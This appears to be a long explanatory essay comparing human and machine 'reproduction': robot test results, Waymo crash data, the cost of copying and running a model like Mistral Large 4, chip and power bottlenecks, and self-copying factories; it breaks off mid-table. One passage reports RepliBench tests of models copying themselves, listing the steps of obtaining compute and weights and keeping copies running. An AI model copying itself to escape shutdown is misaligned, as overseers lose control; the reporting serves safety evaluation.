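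The robot still needed a person to teach it longer tasks. It failed when told to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but it could load the air fryer when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those spoken instructions to train a version that worked without the person.

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its model Gemini Robotics could learn new short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) proposes telling the robot where to make contact with an object instead of describing the task in words. The resulting models beat π0.5 in unfamiliar scenes, again in their developers' own test, but the paper still rates current robots below a young child or a household pet at generalising.

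### An outside test

The largest test by people outside these companies had much less flattering results. From 17 September to 28 October 2026, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five robot models, including π0.5, and three general AI models in offices, libraries, parks, homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. Paid operators made up tasks with whatever objects were around. Two systems then attempted each task in turn, with the same robot and starting position, and the operator didn't know which was which.

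After 5,699 such comparisons at 124 sites, no system had succeeded more than 13 per cent of the time in any of six kinds of task, such as picking things up or opening and closing them. The overall success rate was 30.7 per cent on the tasks operators rated easiest and 0.4 per cent on the hardest. Surprisingly, the general models did slightly better than the specialised ones. In 901 direct comparisons, they made more progress in 394, less in 265 and tied in the rest. Much of the robot models' weakness may therefore be in understanding the task, not just in controlling the arm.

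The results changed completely when the models were first trained on the tasks. In a separate part of the study, each of the five robot models trained on 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded at the test site with the same type of robot, and then attempted it 25 times. Each robot had five tasks.

| Robot | One of its tasks | Best model's average | Weakest model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small single arm | Stand a fallen bottle upright | 82.4% | 36.8% |
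| Research arm | Close a laptop | 84.0% | 16.0% |
| Pair of arms | Take a bowl out of a microwave | 93.6% | 20.0% |
| Walking humanoid | Put clothes in a washing machine | 0% | 0% |

Even with practice, the models' skills were uneven. One model opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never managed to put a marker in a pen holder. π0.5 had the highest average on both the research arm and the pair of arms, though without practice it had ranked last of the five models on the research arm.

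These figures do not directly contradict Physical Intelligence's, because the test did not include the newer π0.7 or Gemini Robotics, and it used different robots and tasks. Companies also usually choose which tasks to publish, whereas these operators invented them on the spot, which is closer to the caretaker's situation. The test isn't wholly independent, because several of its authors also developed MolmoAct2, the robot model that did best without practice. Blind scoring reduces the risk of bias, and a success rate of 13 per cent at most does little to promote the model.

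### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a much longer record outside the laboratory. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), the company reported 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82 per cent lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reported 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

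These are Waymo's own calculations, and the human figure is partly an estimate. People don't report every minor crash to the police, so Waymo applies a 32 per cent correction to the injury crashes, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains. However, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, but in Austin its overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate.

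Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo's cars carry expensive sensors, while the average for human drivers includes old cars and distracted drivers. Some of the difference may therefore come from automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that unusual failures and traffic jams can go unnoticed in overall figures. Deaths are too rare to compare yet, because at the American average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three over the distance Waymo has covered.

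The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people in these cities is fairly strong, but it shows skill more than adaptability. The company sends human drivers to map a new city before the cars carry passengers there, whereas a visitor can rent a car at the airport and drive away. Waymo's cars have also covered more than 300 lifetimes' worth of human driving. Roadworks can suddenly make a familiar place unfamiliar, and in May 2026 the company suspended its motorway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to improve how the cars handle them, according to *Data*, an article from a Tucson news site.

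The cars also have human help. Brooks noted in 2025 that people monitored every driverless service remotely and occasionally sent instructions, except Tesla's, which had a safety operator in the passenger seat. Waymo says its remote staff respond to requests from the car while the software keeps driving. The companies publish little about how often people help, so the crash rates reflect software and people together, in unknown proportions.

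### Data, hardware and reliability

Letting a person steer the robot can help separate the causes of the physical gap. If the person can do the job through the robot's cameras and grippers, the hardware isn't what stops the model. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, operators recorded 100 demonstrations of every task that the humanoid failed, including loading the washing machine. The zeros in the table therefore reflect limits in what the models had learned rather than in the robot's motors.

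Robots probably struggle with unfamiliar rooms and ordinary objects mostly because they lack training data. π0.5 performed better when it was trained on data from more homes, and models that failed at nearly everything without practice often did well after 100 demonstrations, though the tests with and without practice used different tasks. This part of the gap will have closed when a robot in a building it hasn't been trained in can do nine out of ten tasks that an outside tester makes up on the spot.

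Touch is mainly a hardware problem, but it also causes a shortage of data, because a hand without good sensors cannot record touch data. Jointed fingers also have to survive years of use, and Brooks says nobody has made any strong and durable enough for industry. A robot that could quickly find a named object in a closed bag, or light a match in seven seconds, would show real progress. For walking robots, the equivalent would be official approval for a full-size machine to work among people without barriers.

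A robot can be capable of a task and still fail too often to be left alone. The best average success rate in the table, 93.6 per cent, means about one failure in every 16 attempts. A robot that did 200 such tasks a day would fail about 13 times, and someone would have to clear up after it. Waymo achieved its low crash rate by concentrating on one activity for well over a decade, and a household or repair robot would have to do the same for hundreds of activities. Evidence of progress would be months of unattended work in ordinary buildings, with a published count of every time a person stepped in.

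The caretaker's job requires all of this at once, along with the ability to see that a bicycle tube could patch a pipe. None of these experiments came close to testing that, which would mean putting a robot in an unfamiliar building with a fault it hasn't been told about and a box of odds and ends.

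## Reproduction: raising a person and copying a model

Even a robot that could do the caretaker's job would have to be built in a factory. The argument from cheap reproduction starts from the fact that people make more people without factories or engineers, and mostly because they want to. A child builds its own body out of food, heals most of its injuries and learns its first language without lessons. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly what two LED light bulbs use, and the whole body averages about 100 watts on 2,000 kilocalories a day.

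In 2019 a sceptic about AGI argued that Earth already had 7,714,576,923 "AGI algorithms", meaning people, and that anyone could use most of them for less than two dollars an hour. The sceptic added that nobody complains about a shortage of human brains, and asked why artificial ones would help. But that price covers only an hour of an adult's work, because the adult's family and government have already paid for the upbringing. A struggle for control would also depend on how fast each side could add workers, whether or not the world needed them.

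### Raising a person

The latest official American estimate, published by the Department of Agriculture in 2017, put the cost of raising a child born in 2015 at $233,610 for a middle-income married couple. This covers housing, food, childcare and other expenses up to the age of 17, and is roughly $320,000 at recent prices. American state schools spent about $16,500 per pupil in the 2023 financial year, or some $215,000 over 13 years at that rate. Raising an American to 18 therefore costs more than half a million dollars, not counting university or the parents' unpaid time. A doctor needs at least 11 more years of study and training.

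Unskilled labour can produce a baby, but teachers and other skilled people supply much of what makes an adult useful. Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that half a million dollars is what Americans choose to spend on a child, and that a child can be raised for less. Birth rates are highest in some of the poorest countries, and people raised farmers, builders and soldiers for thousands of years before most children went to school. But spending more money does not shorten the 18 years it takes to raise a child to adulthood.

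This limits how fast a population can grow. At a constant yearly growth rate r, the doubling time in years is

ln 2 / ln(1 + r).

World population grew fastest in the early 1960s, at about 2.3 per cent a year, a rate that would double it in about 30 years. Growth soon slowed, so the fastest actual doubling, from 2.5 to 5 billion, took 37 years, from 1950 to 1987. Some small groups have grown faster. The Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America whose families averaged about ten children, grew from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950. Their population doubled about every 16 years, which is probably close to the fastest a human population can grow.

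Most people now want far smaller families. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations put world fertility at about 2.25 births per woman, down from about 5 in the 1960s and just above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable. It expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. People could decide to have more children in response to a threat, but those children would take nearly two decades to grow up.

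### The three costs of a machine worker

An AI company pays to train a model once, to copy the file each time, and to run each copy for as long as it works. If F is the cost of training, N the number of copies, c the cost of copying the file, r the cost of running one copy for an hour and t the number of hours it works, each copy costs

F/N + c + rt.

People have no equivalent of the division by N, because every child has to go through its own upbringing and schooling.

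Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, is a useful example because anyone can download its weights. According to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*, the company trained it from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If training took 100 days, and each chip rented for $4 an hour and used 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the run would have cost about $36 million and used about 14 million kilowatt-hours. The same money would raise and school about 70 Americans. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years, so the same electricity would power about 3,900 brains for that long.

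The real cost was higher, because this figure leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. But $36 million divided among 100,000 copies is about $360 each, and among a million copies it is $36. Training is the expensive part of making a machine worker, and the company doesn't have to repeat it for each copy.

### Why a copy arrives already trained

An exact copy of a model's weights has all the model's skills from the start. A person's skills are mostly in the connections between nerve cells, which nobody can read out of one brain and write into another, and genes contain no record of what the parents learned.

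Improvements spread in the same way. Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4 in early October 2026, then gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, before releasing the weights on the 29th. Everyone who downloaded the weights got the improved model, whose score on a test of programming tasks had risen from 28 to 41 per cent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

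An operator can also copy an agent in the middle of a job. While a model works, the computer keeps a record in memory of the text processed so far, and the operator can duplicate that record along with the weights. An agent that has spent an hour exploring a company's files can thus become ten agents, each with the same information about the files. This partly makes up for the model's inability to store what it learns in its weights.

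### Copying Mistral Large 4

The model has about 1.05 trillion weights, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). At one byte (eight bits) per weight, the file is 1.05 terabytes. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes

(1.05 × 10¹² × 8) / 10¹⁰ = 840 seconds,

or 14 minutes. There is also a compressed version, which stores most weights in about four bits and takes up about 610 gigabytes. It would arrive in about eight minutes. An ordinary home connection of 100 megabits a second would need most of a day for the full file.

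Running the model is harder. Its designers divided much of it into 128 parts called experts. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, each step of computation uses only four of them, plus one that is always active, so about 52 billion weights take part. (Mistral gave the number as 49 billion at the preview.) Each active weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so producing one token takes about 104 billion operations. This excludes the work of relating the token to the earlier text, which grows with the length of that text.

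Nvidia rates its B200 chip at about 9 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations a second, enough in theory to run more than 2,000 copies at 40 tokens a second each. In practice, memory limits the number to far fewer. The next token may need any of the experts, so the chips have to hold all the weights, including idle ones. Copies on the same chips can share one set of weights, but each needs its own record of the text it is working on.

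A model can run on a machine whose graphics chips cannot hold all its weights, but it runs slowly. *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a hobbyist's home-built machine running a model with 2.8 trillion weights. The model's file takes up 865 gigabytes even after heavy compression, while the two graphics chips hold 48. Most of the weights sit in slower memory, and the machine produces 3.11 tokens a second. Moving nearly half the file into faster memory had raised its speed by 41 per cent, with no change to the chips.

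The number of copies that fit can be estimated with a few assumptions:

- The operator uses the 610-gigabyte version, which Stanciuc says can run on four B200 or B300 chips.
- A B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory and a B300 has 288. Both can read 8 terabytes a second.
- Each copy works on 100,000 tokens of text, about the length of a novel.
- Each token of text takes up about 70 kilobytes of memory. This is the figure that Owen (2026), in *DeepSeek MLA*, calculates for another large model, DeepSeek-V3, and Mistral's may differ. Each copy then needs about 7 gigabytes.
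- The chips read their entire memory once for each round of tokens, and nothing else takes up space or time.

| Hardware | Memory left after the weights | Copies at once | Copies per chip | Tokens a second for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 linked B200 chips | 110 GB | 15 | about 4 | about 44 |
| 4 linked B300 chips | 542 GB | 77 | about 19 | about 28 |
| 72 linked B200 chips | 12,350 GB | about 1,750 | about 24 | about 44 |

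Each chip in these set-ups therefore serves between 4 and 24 copies, though no single chip could hold the weights. The number depends heavily on how much text each copy handles. Four B200s would have room for only one copy handling the model's maximum of a million tokens, but about 150 copies handling 10,000 tokens each, the length of a long chat.

A copy can also run outside a data centre. Spider's Web reports about 15 tokens a second on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. The computer must have run a version smaller than 610 gigabytes. Compressed versions are as small as 298 gigabytes, but they are somewhat less accurate.

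### Energy per copy

Half of an eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 7 kilowatts, so 15 copies would use nearly 480 watts each. A rack of 72 chips draws about 120 kilowatts, or less than 70 watts for each of its 1,750 copies. NVIDIA claims that the same kind of rack is much more efficient when running the model's predecessor, Mistral Large 3, generating more than 5 million tokens a second per megawatt, with each user receiving 40 tokens a second. That is 125,000 users per megawatt, or 8 watts each.

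The company sells the hardware and presumably chose favourable conditions, such as short texts. Even so, the energy per copy ranges from less than half to about 24 times what a brain uses, and the middle of the range is close to what a human body uses. The brain's efficiency is therefore a weak reason to expect people to outnumber machines. The energy per finished job matters more but is harder to compare. At 40 tokens a second, a copy writes about 30 words a second, far faster than anyone can type, but most of those words may follow a wrong approach.

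### Identical copies make identical mistakes

Sexual reproduction is slow, but it shuffles genes, and each child then has a different life. If ten engineers check a bridge design, one may notice what the other nine missed, because they have had different teachers and remember different failures. Ten copies of a model have the same training, with the same gaps, so they are more likely to miss the same flaw.

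The loss can be calculated. If n advisers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ, averaging their estimates helps only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0 a thousand advisers count as a thousand. With ρ = 0.5 they count as about two, and adding another million would hardly help.

Even separately trained models make similar errors. In "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Copies of a single model are probably more alike than separately trained models are.

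Operators can add some variety. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so two copies seldom write the same text. An operator can also give the copies different instructions, documents and tools, or have models from several companies check each other. Variety helps with mistakes that come from an unlucky choice of approach, but not when the model lacks the knowledge to recognise the right answer.

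In a conflict, being identical would be a serious weakness for copies of a model. The trick that beat KataGo at Go worked repeatedly, and it would have worked on any other copy with the same weights. Defenders who found such a flaw in a hostile model could use it against every copy at once. People also make common mistakes, but no single trick fools everybody. Identical copies have advantages too. Each can predict fairly well what the others will do, and if one has a goal that conflicts with its owner's, the others probably have it as well.

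### How many AI workers there could be

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published the best-known early estimate in "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022). He argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The sum works out if, for example, training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

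10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10⁸,

or about 300 million.

The essay was influential because his reasoning doesn't require the copies to be cleverer than people. But 10³⁰ operations is about 2,000 times as many as the largest training runs known in 2025 used, and a calculation based only on operations ignores memory. On the assumptions in the table, the 3,800 chips that trained Mistral Large 4 could run about 90,000 copies of it at once. This is a large workforce for one company, but it is smaller than the population of Luxembourg.

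Later estimates are mostly in the millions or below. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Epoch AI estimated in 2025, with very wide margins of error, that OpenAI already had enough computing power for roughly 7 million "digital workers", but only for the limited range of tasks that GPT-5 could do. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a leading company runs 200,000 copies of an expert AI programmer in 2027, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed.

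These figures are hard to compare, because a "copy" may be a program that answers questions or a complete substitute for an employee. Seven million digital workers would equal about 0.2 per cent of the roughly 3.6 billion people who have jobs, and they could not do most of those jobs. Mistral Large 4 still fails more than half the tasks in the programming test on which it had improved so much, so 90,000 copies of it are not equivalent to 90,000 programmers.

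The rate of growth matters more than the present number. In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimated that the number of AI systems of a given ability that the world could run was growing about 25-fold a year. They attributed a factor of 2.5 to more hardware and a factor of 10 to running models more efficiently. If so, the number doubles about every 11 weeks, while even the Hutterites needed 16 years to double theirs. Neither population can keep growing at its rate indefinitely, and the growth in AI systems depends on the supply of chips and power. But a population of 90,000 growing 25-fold a year would pass 8 billion in less than four years.

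### The price of a token and the price of a job

Kelly expected cost to keep machines from replacing people, but the price of tokens has fallen sharply. In 2025 Epoch AI tracked the price of a fixed level of performance on several tests. It had fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of difficult science questions, for instance, had fallen about 40-fold a year.

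At these prices, running a copy costs about as much as the sceptic's two-dollar worker. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens that Large 4 writes, so an hour of writing at 40 tokens a second costs about 30 cents. Text the model reads costs $0.70 per million tokens, or $0.07 if the computer has stored it from an earlier step. An agent that takes 100 steps in an hour and reads 100,000 tokens at each step reads 10 million tokens. Reading and writing together cost about $1 an hour if nearly all of the text it reads is already stored, and about $7.30 if none of it is.

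The other side of the dispute argues that the cost of a finished task matters more than the price of a token. Newer models often use many more tokens because they reason at length before they answer. Stanciuc reports that Mistral Large 4 needs 47 per cent fewer tokens per programming task than a rival with a similar score, so a customer who compared only the prices per token would misjudge which was cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the ARC games cost many times what the human players were paid. In early 2026 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used METR's data to argue that agents become much more expensive per hour of equivalent human work as tasks approach the limit of the agents' abilities, and that some already cost about as much as people.

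Failures also have to be paid for. If an attempt costs m in computing and c in human time to set up and check, and succeeds with probability s, the average cost of a finished job is

(m + c) / s.

Suppose an agent gets 35 per cent of jobs right, which was OpenAI's success rate in October 2026 for research tasks of four to eight hours. If each attempt takes $10 of computing and $50 of a person's time, each correct job costs about $171. Making the computing ten times cheaper would lower that to about $146, while doubling the success rate would lower it to about $86. Results can therefore be expensive even when tokens are cheap, and improving reliability often saves more than cutting the price of computing.

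Both sides are right about what they measure. For a job that machines already do well, the price soon falls far below a human wage. In METR's original study of task length, most successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. For a job at the edge of a model's ability, the machine may cost more than the person, but such jobs tend to become cheap to automate within a year. The "at a higher cost" version of the reproduction claim therefore holds for a shrinking set of mental tasks. It is much stronger for robots, because each one needs its own motors and hands.

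### Copying without human help

So far, people have decided when to copy a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied whether models could copy themselves. Its RepliBench tests, published in 2025, divide the problem into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, setting up a working copy, and keeping it running. The tests contain 65 tasks in 20 groups, all in controlled settings.

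The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups with ten tries at each task, and in 9 groups on the hardest versions. The testers concluded that no model they tested posed a credible threat of copying itself in the real world, though many of the separate skills were present and improving quickly. Models had particular trouble with identity checks and setting up copies that would last. In December 2025, the Institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

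Success on separate tasks exaggerates what a model could do alone, since a real attempt would need every step to work in sequence while people tried to stop it. If each of the four parts succeeded 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. But one success could be enough, because the copy could try again. A test in which models can fail harmlessly also doesn't measure how likely they are to try without being asked.

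For a model with public weights, the second of the four parts is already trivial. Mistral cannot recall the files that people have downloaded, so shutting down one copy would not eliminate the model. An unauthorised copy would still need a computer to run on. Although the file can be transferred in 14 minutes, running a useful number of copies of a model this size would require racks of expensive chips that take months to make and that somebody owns, powers and repairs.

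## Reproduction: building chips, robots and power plants

Copying a model's weights takes minutes, but chips and other hardware have to be manufactured, using some of the most complex supply chains people have ever built. The stronger version of the argument from cheap reproduction is therefore about hardware.

### Making an AI chip

Nvidia's B200, the chip used above to estimate how many copies of a model can run at once, contains 208 billion transistors (tiny electronic switches). Making one goes roughly like this:

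1. Chemical plants purify silicon. Other companies melt it, pull it into a single large crystal and slice the crystal into *wafers*, discs 30 centimetres across.
2. A chip factory, or *fab*, coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects part of the circuit pattern onto it. This step is called *lithography*.
3. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, add layers of metal or insulation, or alter the silicon by firing atoms into it.
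4. The fab repeats steps 2 and 3 dozens of times. A wafer goes through more than 1,000 operations in about three months.
5. A packaging plant cuts up the wafer, mounts two of the pieces next to eight stacks of memory, and tests the result.

Lithography is the hardest of these steps to reproduce elsewhere. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A laser produces this light by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turning them into a gas so hot that it glows at this wavelength. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that use this light. Each weighs about 180 tonnes and costs around $200 million, and ASML sold 44 of them in 2024.

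The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the B200 and most of the world's other advanced chips. It began building a fab in Arizona in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it announced a delay because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. Large-scale production began at the end of 2024, more than three years after construction started, even though TSMC already had the money, the designs and a working fab in Taiwan.

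Chips also fail. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 220 interruptions caused by faulty chips or their memory, or about 9 a year for every 100 chips. Some faulty chips may have worked again after a restart, but if every fault were permanent and nobody replaced the failed chips, half would have failed in a little over seven years.

### Memory and electricity

AI chips need *high-bandwidth memory*, which is made of stacked memory chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. Each gigabyte takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones and laptops. By October 2025, SK Hynix had sold its entire output for 2026. Two months later, Micron said it could supply only half to two-thirds of what several major customers wanted, and that it expected the shortage to last beyond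 2026. The first wafers from its new fab in Idaho were not due until mid-2027.

Electricity is the other main constraint. In November 2025 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said his company had chips it could not plug in because it did not have enough buildings with power. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, expected orders and reservations to reach about 80 gigawatts by the end of that year. It planned to produce 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026, so a new customer would wait about four years.

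A gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would run about 8,300 of the 72-chip racks described earlier, not counting cooling. At 1,750 copies of Mistral Large 4 per rack, that is about 14.6 million copies. Eight billion copies would need about 550 gigawatts, or about 16 per cent of the world's average electricity output. GE Vernova alone would need 27 years to build enough turbines, but power can also come from other sources, such as the 277 gigawatts or so of solar panels that China installed in 2024, which should average around 40 gigawatts over day and night.

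None of these limits is permanent. They are backlogs, and the suppliers are building more factories. But people are building those factories, so a defender of the reproduction claim can argue that machines still depend on humans to reproduce.

### Butler's reply about the bee

The objection that machines cannot reproduce without people dates back at least to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which also answers it. In the novel, a treatise persuades the people of a country to destroy most of their machines by arguing that machines are evolving and will one day rule them. Its fictional author answers the objection by pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The author argues that the bee is "part of the reproductive system of the clover", and that people are part of the reproductive system of machines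 in the same way.

In the treatise, Butler's fictional author also answers the objection that machines do not produce their own kind, since no thimble ever made a thimble. The answer is that few creatures do so directly. A butterfly lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar, then a chrysalis, and only then another butterfly. The author concedes that machines so far have only "the germ of a true reproductive system".

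The comparison with clover shows that a species can multiply even if it needs help, but not that the help will always be available. In New Zealand, where Butler had farmed sheep, red clover set little seed because there were no bumblebees. Farmers had to keep importing seed until settlers introduced the insects in 1885. Unlike a bee, a technician can also go on strike. The reproduction claim depends on whether machines could take over the technician's work too.

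### Von Neumann's design

There are also objections in principle to a machine that copies itself without help. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, lists several. One is that a machine can only make something simpler than itself. Another is that the machine would have to contain a complete description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

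The mathematician John von Neumann solved this problem in the late 1940s with a design that has four parts:

- A *constructor*, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine.
- A *copier*, B, duplicates any description without acting on it.
- A *controller*, C, runs the constructor and then the copier, puts the new description into the new machine, and switches it on.
- A *description*, D, specifies A, B and C.

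The result is that

(A + B + C) + D → (A + B + C) + D,

plus the original, which is still there. The description does not have to describe itself, because the machine uses it twice. The constructor treats it as instructions, and the copier treats it as a thing to duplicate. Living cells do the same with their DNA. They read genes in order to make proteins, and when they divide they copy all the DNA whatever it says. Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

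He proved that the scheme works on an imaginary grid, in which each square can be in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. He described a physical version only informally. This machine floats in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks it against the instructions, and throws it back if it is the wrong one.

This version is weak as engineering because somebody has to supply the sea of parts. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the parts are free and already quite advanced. Their extreme case is a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished. Von Neumann's proof refutes the claim that self-copying is logically impossible, and so removes one argument for the "never" version of the reproduction claim. But it doesn't show how to get from rock to a motor or a memory chip, or how long that would take.

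### The lunar factory

The NASA study, held in California in the summer of 1980, tried to design a machine that would start with rock. Its team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Robots would melt the soil into paving slabs and dig up more soil as ore. One part of the factory would extract metals and other materials, another would turn them into parts, and a third would assemble the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells would provide power. Freitas and Zachary (1981) estimate that the seed could produce 100 tons of its own components in a year, enough to copy itself.

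Both numbers were starting assumptions. The team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly have landed that much, and picked one year as a trial replication time. Freitas and Zachary then checked whether the masses and power requirements looked consistent with that time. They call their figures crude estimates.

The hardest part of the design is what engineers call *closure*, which means that the factory can make everything it consists of. Each part needs tools to make it, and the tools are made of parts. Suppose that making each part requires, on average, q parts of new kinds. Starting from one part, the total number of kinds is

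1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q),

provided that q is less than 1. With q = 0.9 the list is 10 times as long as it was at the start, and with q = 0.99 it is 100 times as long. If q is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory cannot copy itself.

Freitas and Zachary calculate that the factory could get all its materials from lunar soil, but suggest that it may be cheaper to import 5 to 10 per cent of what it needs from Earth. These imports, which engineers nicknamed "vitamin parts", might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies found a similar share, 4 to 10 per cent, but for space factories that were not meant to copy themselves.

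Even at a few per cent, the need for imports doubles whenever the number of factories does. After ten doublings there would be 1,024 factories, and building the 1,023 new ones would have taken roughly 5,000 to 10,000 tons of vitamin parts. The list also includes microelectronics, which an AI system can least do without, so a factory that makes everything else could multiply robot bodies but not the chips that control them.

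Even for raw materials alone, the last few per cent are hard to supply. Freitas and Zachary calculate how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each ton of its own mass. A design using 18 chemical elements would need 45 tons. If the factory had the same mix of 84 elements as American industry, it would need 2,984 tons, because some of those elements are very rare in lunar soil. In both cases, about 14 tons or less would supply 90 per cent of the material. This is a strong reason for a self-copying industry to use simpler materials than ours, even though it would lose some performance.

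Their growth forecast is much too optimistic. They write that output could reach about a million tons a year within ten years. If setup takes the first year and the number of factories then doubles annually, there will be 2⁹ = 512 factories at the end of the tenth year, producing about 51,000 tons a year. To reach a million, they assume that all the factories work together on each new one without getting in each other's way, which would require a thousand factories to finish the next one in under nine hours.

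*Bootstrapping Space Industry*, a more recent lunar plan, starts with machines that cannot copy themselves. People on Earth would steer them at first, and about 12 tonnes of equipment would go to the Moon over some 20 years while industry there gradually made more of its own parts. This postpones the difficulty of self-replication but does not remove it. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls closure of nearly 100 per cent the most critical issue, because the factory has to make every component and every tool for making components. Nobody has built a machine that does this from raw materials.

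### Robots that build robots

Robots have been helping to build other robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary reported that the Japanese company Fanuc was about to open a plant in which robots would make robots "virtually without human intervention". The plant was to start with 100 supervisory staff and an annual output of about $70 million, and to grow within five years to 200 staff and $300 million. An ordinary plant would have had more than ten times as many workers. Fanuc is now known for machine shops that run for weeks with nobody in them, but it still employs roughly 10,000 people and buys its chips from other companies.

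Factories had 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body. The number had grown by 9 per cent in a year and had more than doubled in seven. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, and IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. Most are fixed arms that repeat a programmed movement such as a weld. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) counted 542,000 installations in 2024, and its *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) valued the market at $16.7 billion. If both figures are for the same year, the average robot cost about $31,000, excluding the cost of fitting it into a production line.

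People far outnumber these robots in manufacturing. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66 workers, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). At that ratio, five million robots imply a workforce of about 330 million. Even South Korea, which has the most robots relative to its manufacturing workforce, has more than nine workers for each robot.

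Humanoids are the natural candidates for jobs that fixed arms cannot do. The consultancy Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). Shipments have since risen quickly, but estimates vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026: 19,100, more than 22,000, and more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. The counts differ partly because some include robots on wheels. Unitree, a leading maker of walking robots, objects to including them, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

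The middle count comes from the market analysts at Counterpoint Research, who expect more than 50,000 for the full year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). They had counted over 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, and that PrimeBOT, which makes small consumer robots, went from 5,000 units to 10,000 in two weeks. Those figures are totals since production began, and a factory running at a constant speed would also double its total in two weeks, but only once.

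Robot prices have fallen sharply. ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) gives figures from Unitree's prospectus that show how much of the fall came from cheaper production.

| Unitree humanoids | 2023 | First nine months of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
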